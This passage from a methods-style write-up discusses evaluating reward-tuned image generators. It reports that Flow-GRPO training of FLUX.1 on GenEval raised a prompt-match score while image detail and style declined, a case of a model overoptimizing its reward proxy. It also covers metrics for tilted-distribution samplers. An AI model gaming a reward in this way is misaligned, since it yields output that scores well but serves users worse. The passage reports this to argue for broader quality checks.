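The quality check has to cover something the reward doesn't measure. When Wang, Chen and colleagues trained FLUX.1 on GenEval with Flow-GRPO, UnifiedReward's prompt-match score rose from 3.30 to 3.45, but its style score fell from 3.24 to 3.09. GenEval's prompts don't describe finer details, so the prompt-match score could rise even as the images lost those details.

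A sampler that targets the tilted distribution needs a different main metric, because its average reward can overshoot the target's. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) reports the absolute difference between the two averages, so overshooting by 0.2 counts the same as falling short by 0.2. It estimates the target's average by reweighting base-model samples. The averages can match even when the distributions differ, so papers on these samplers still need to report diversity and distance.
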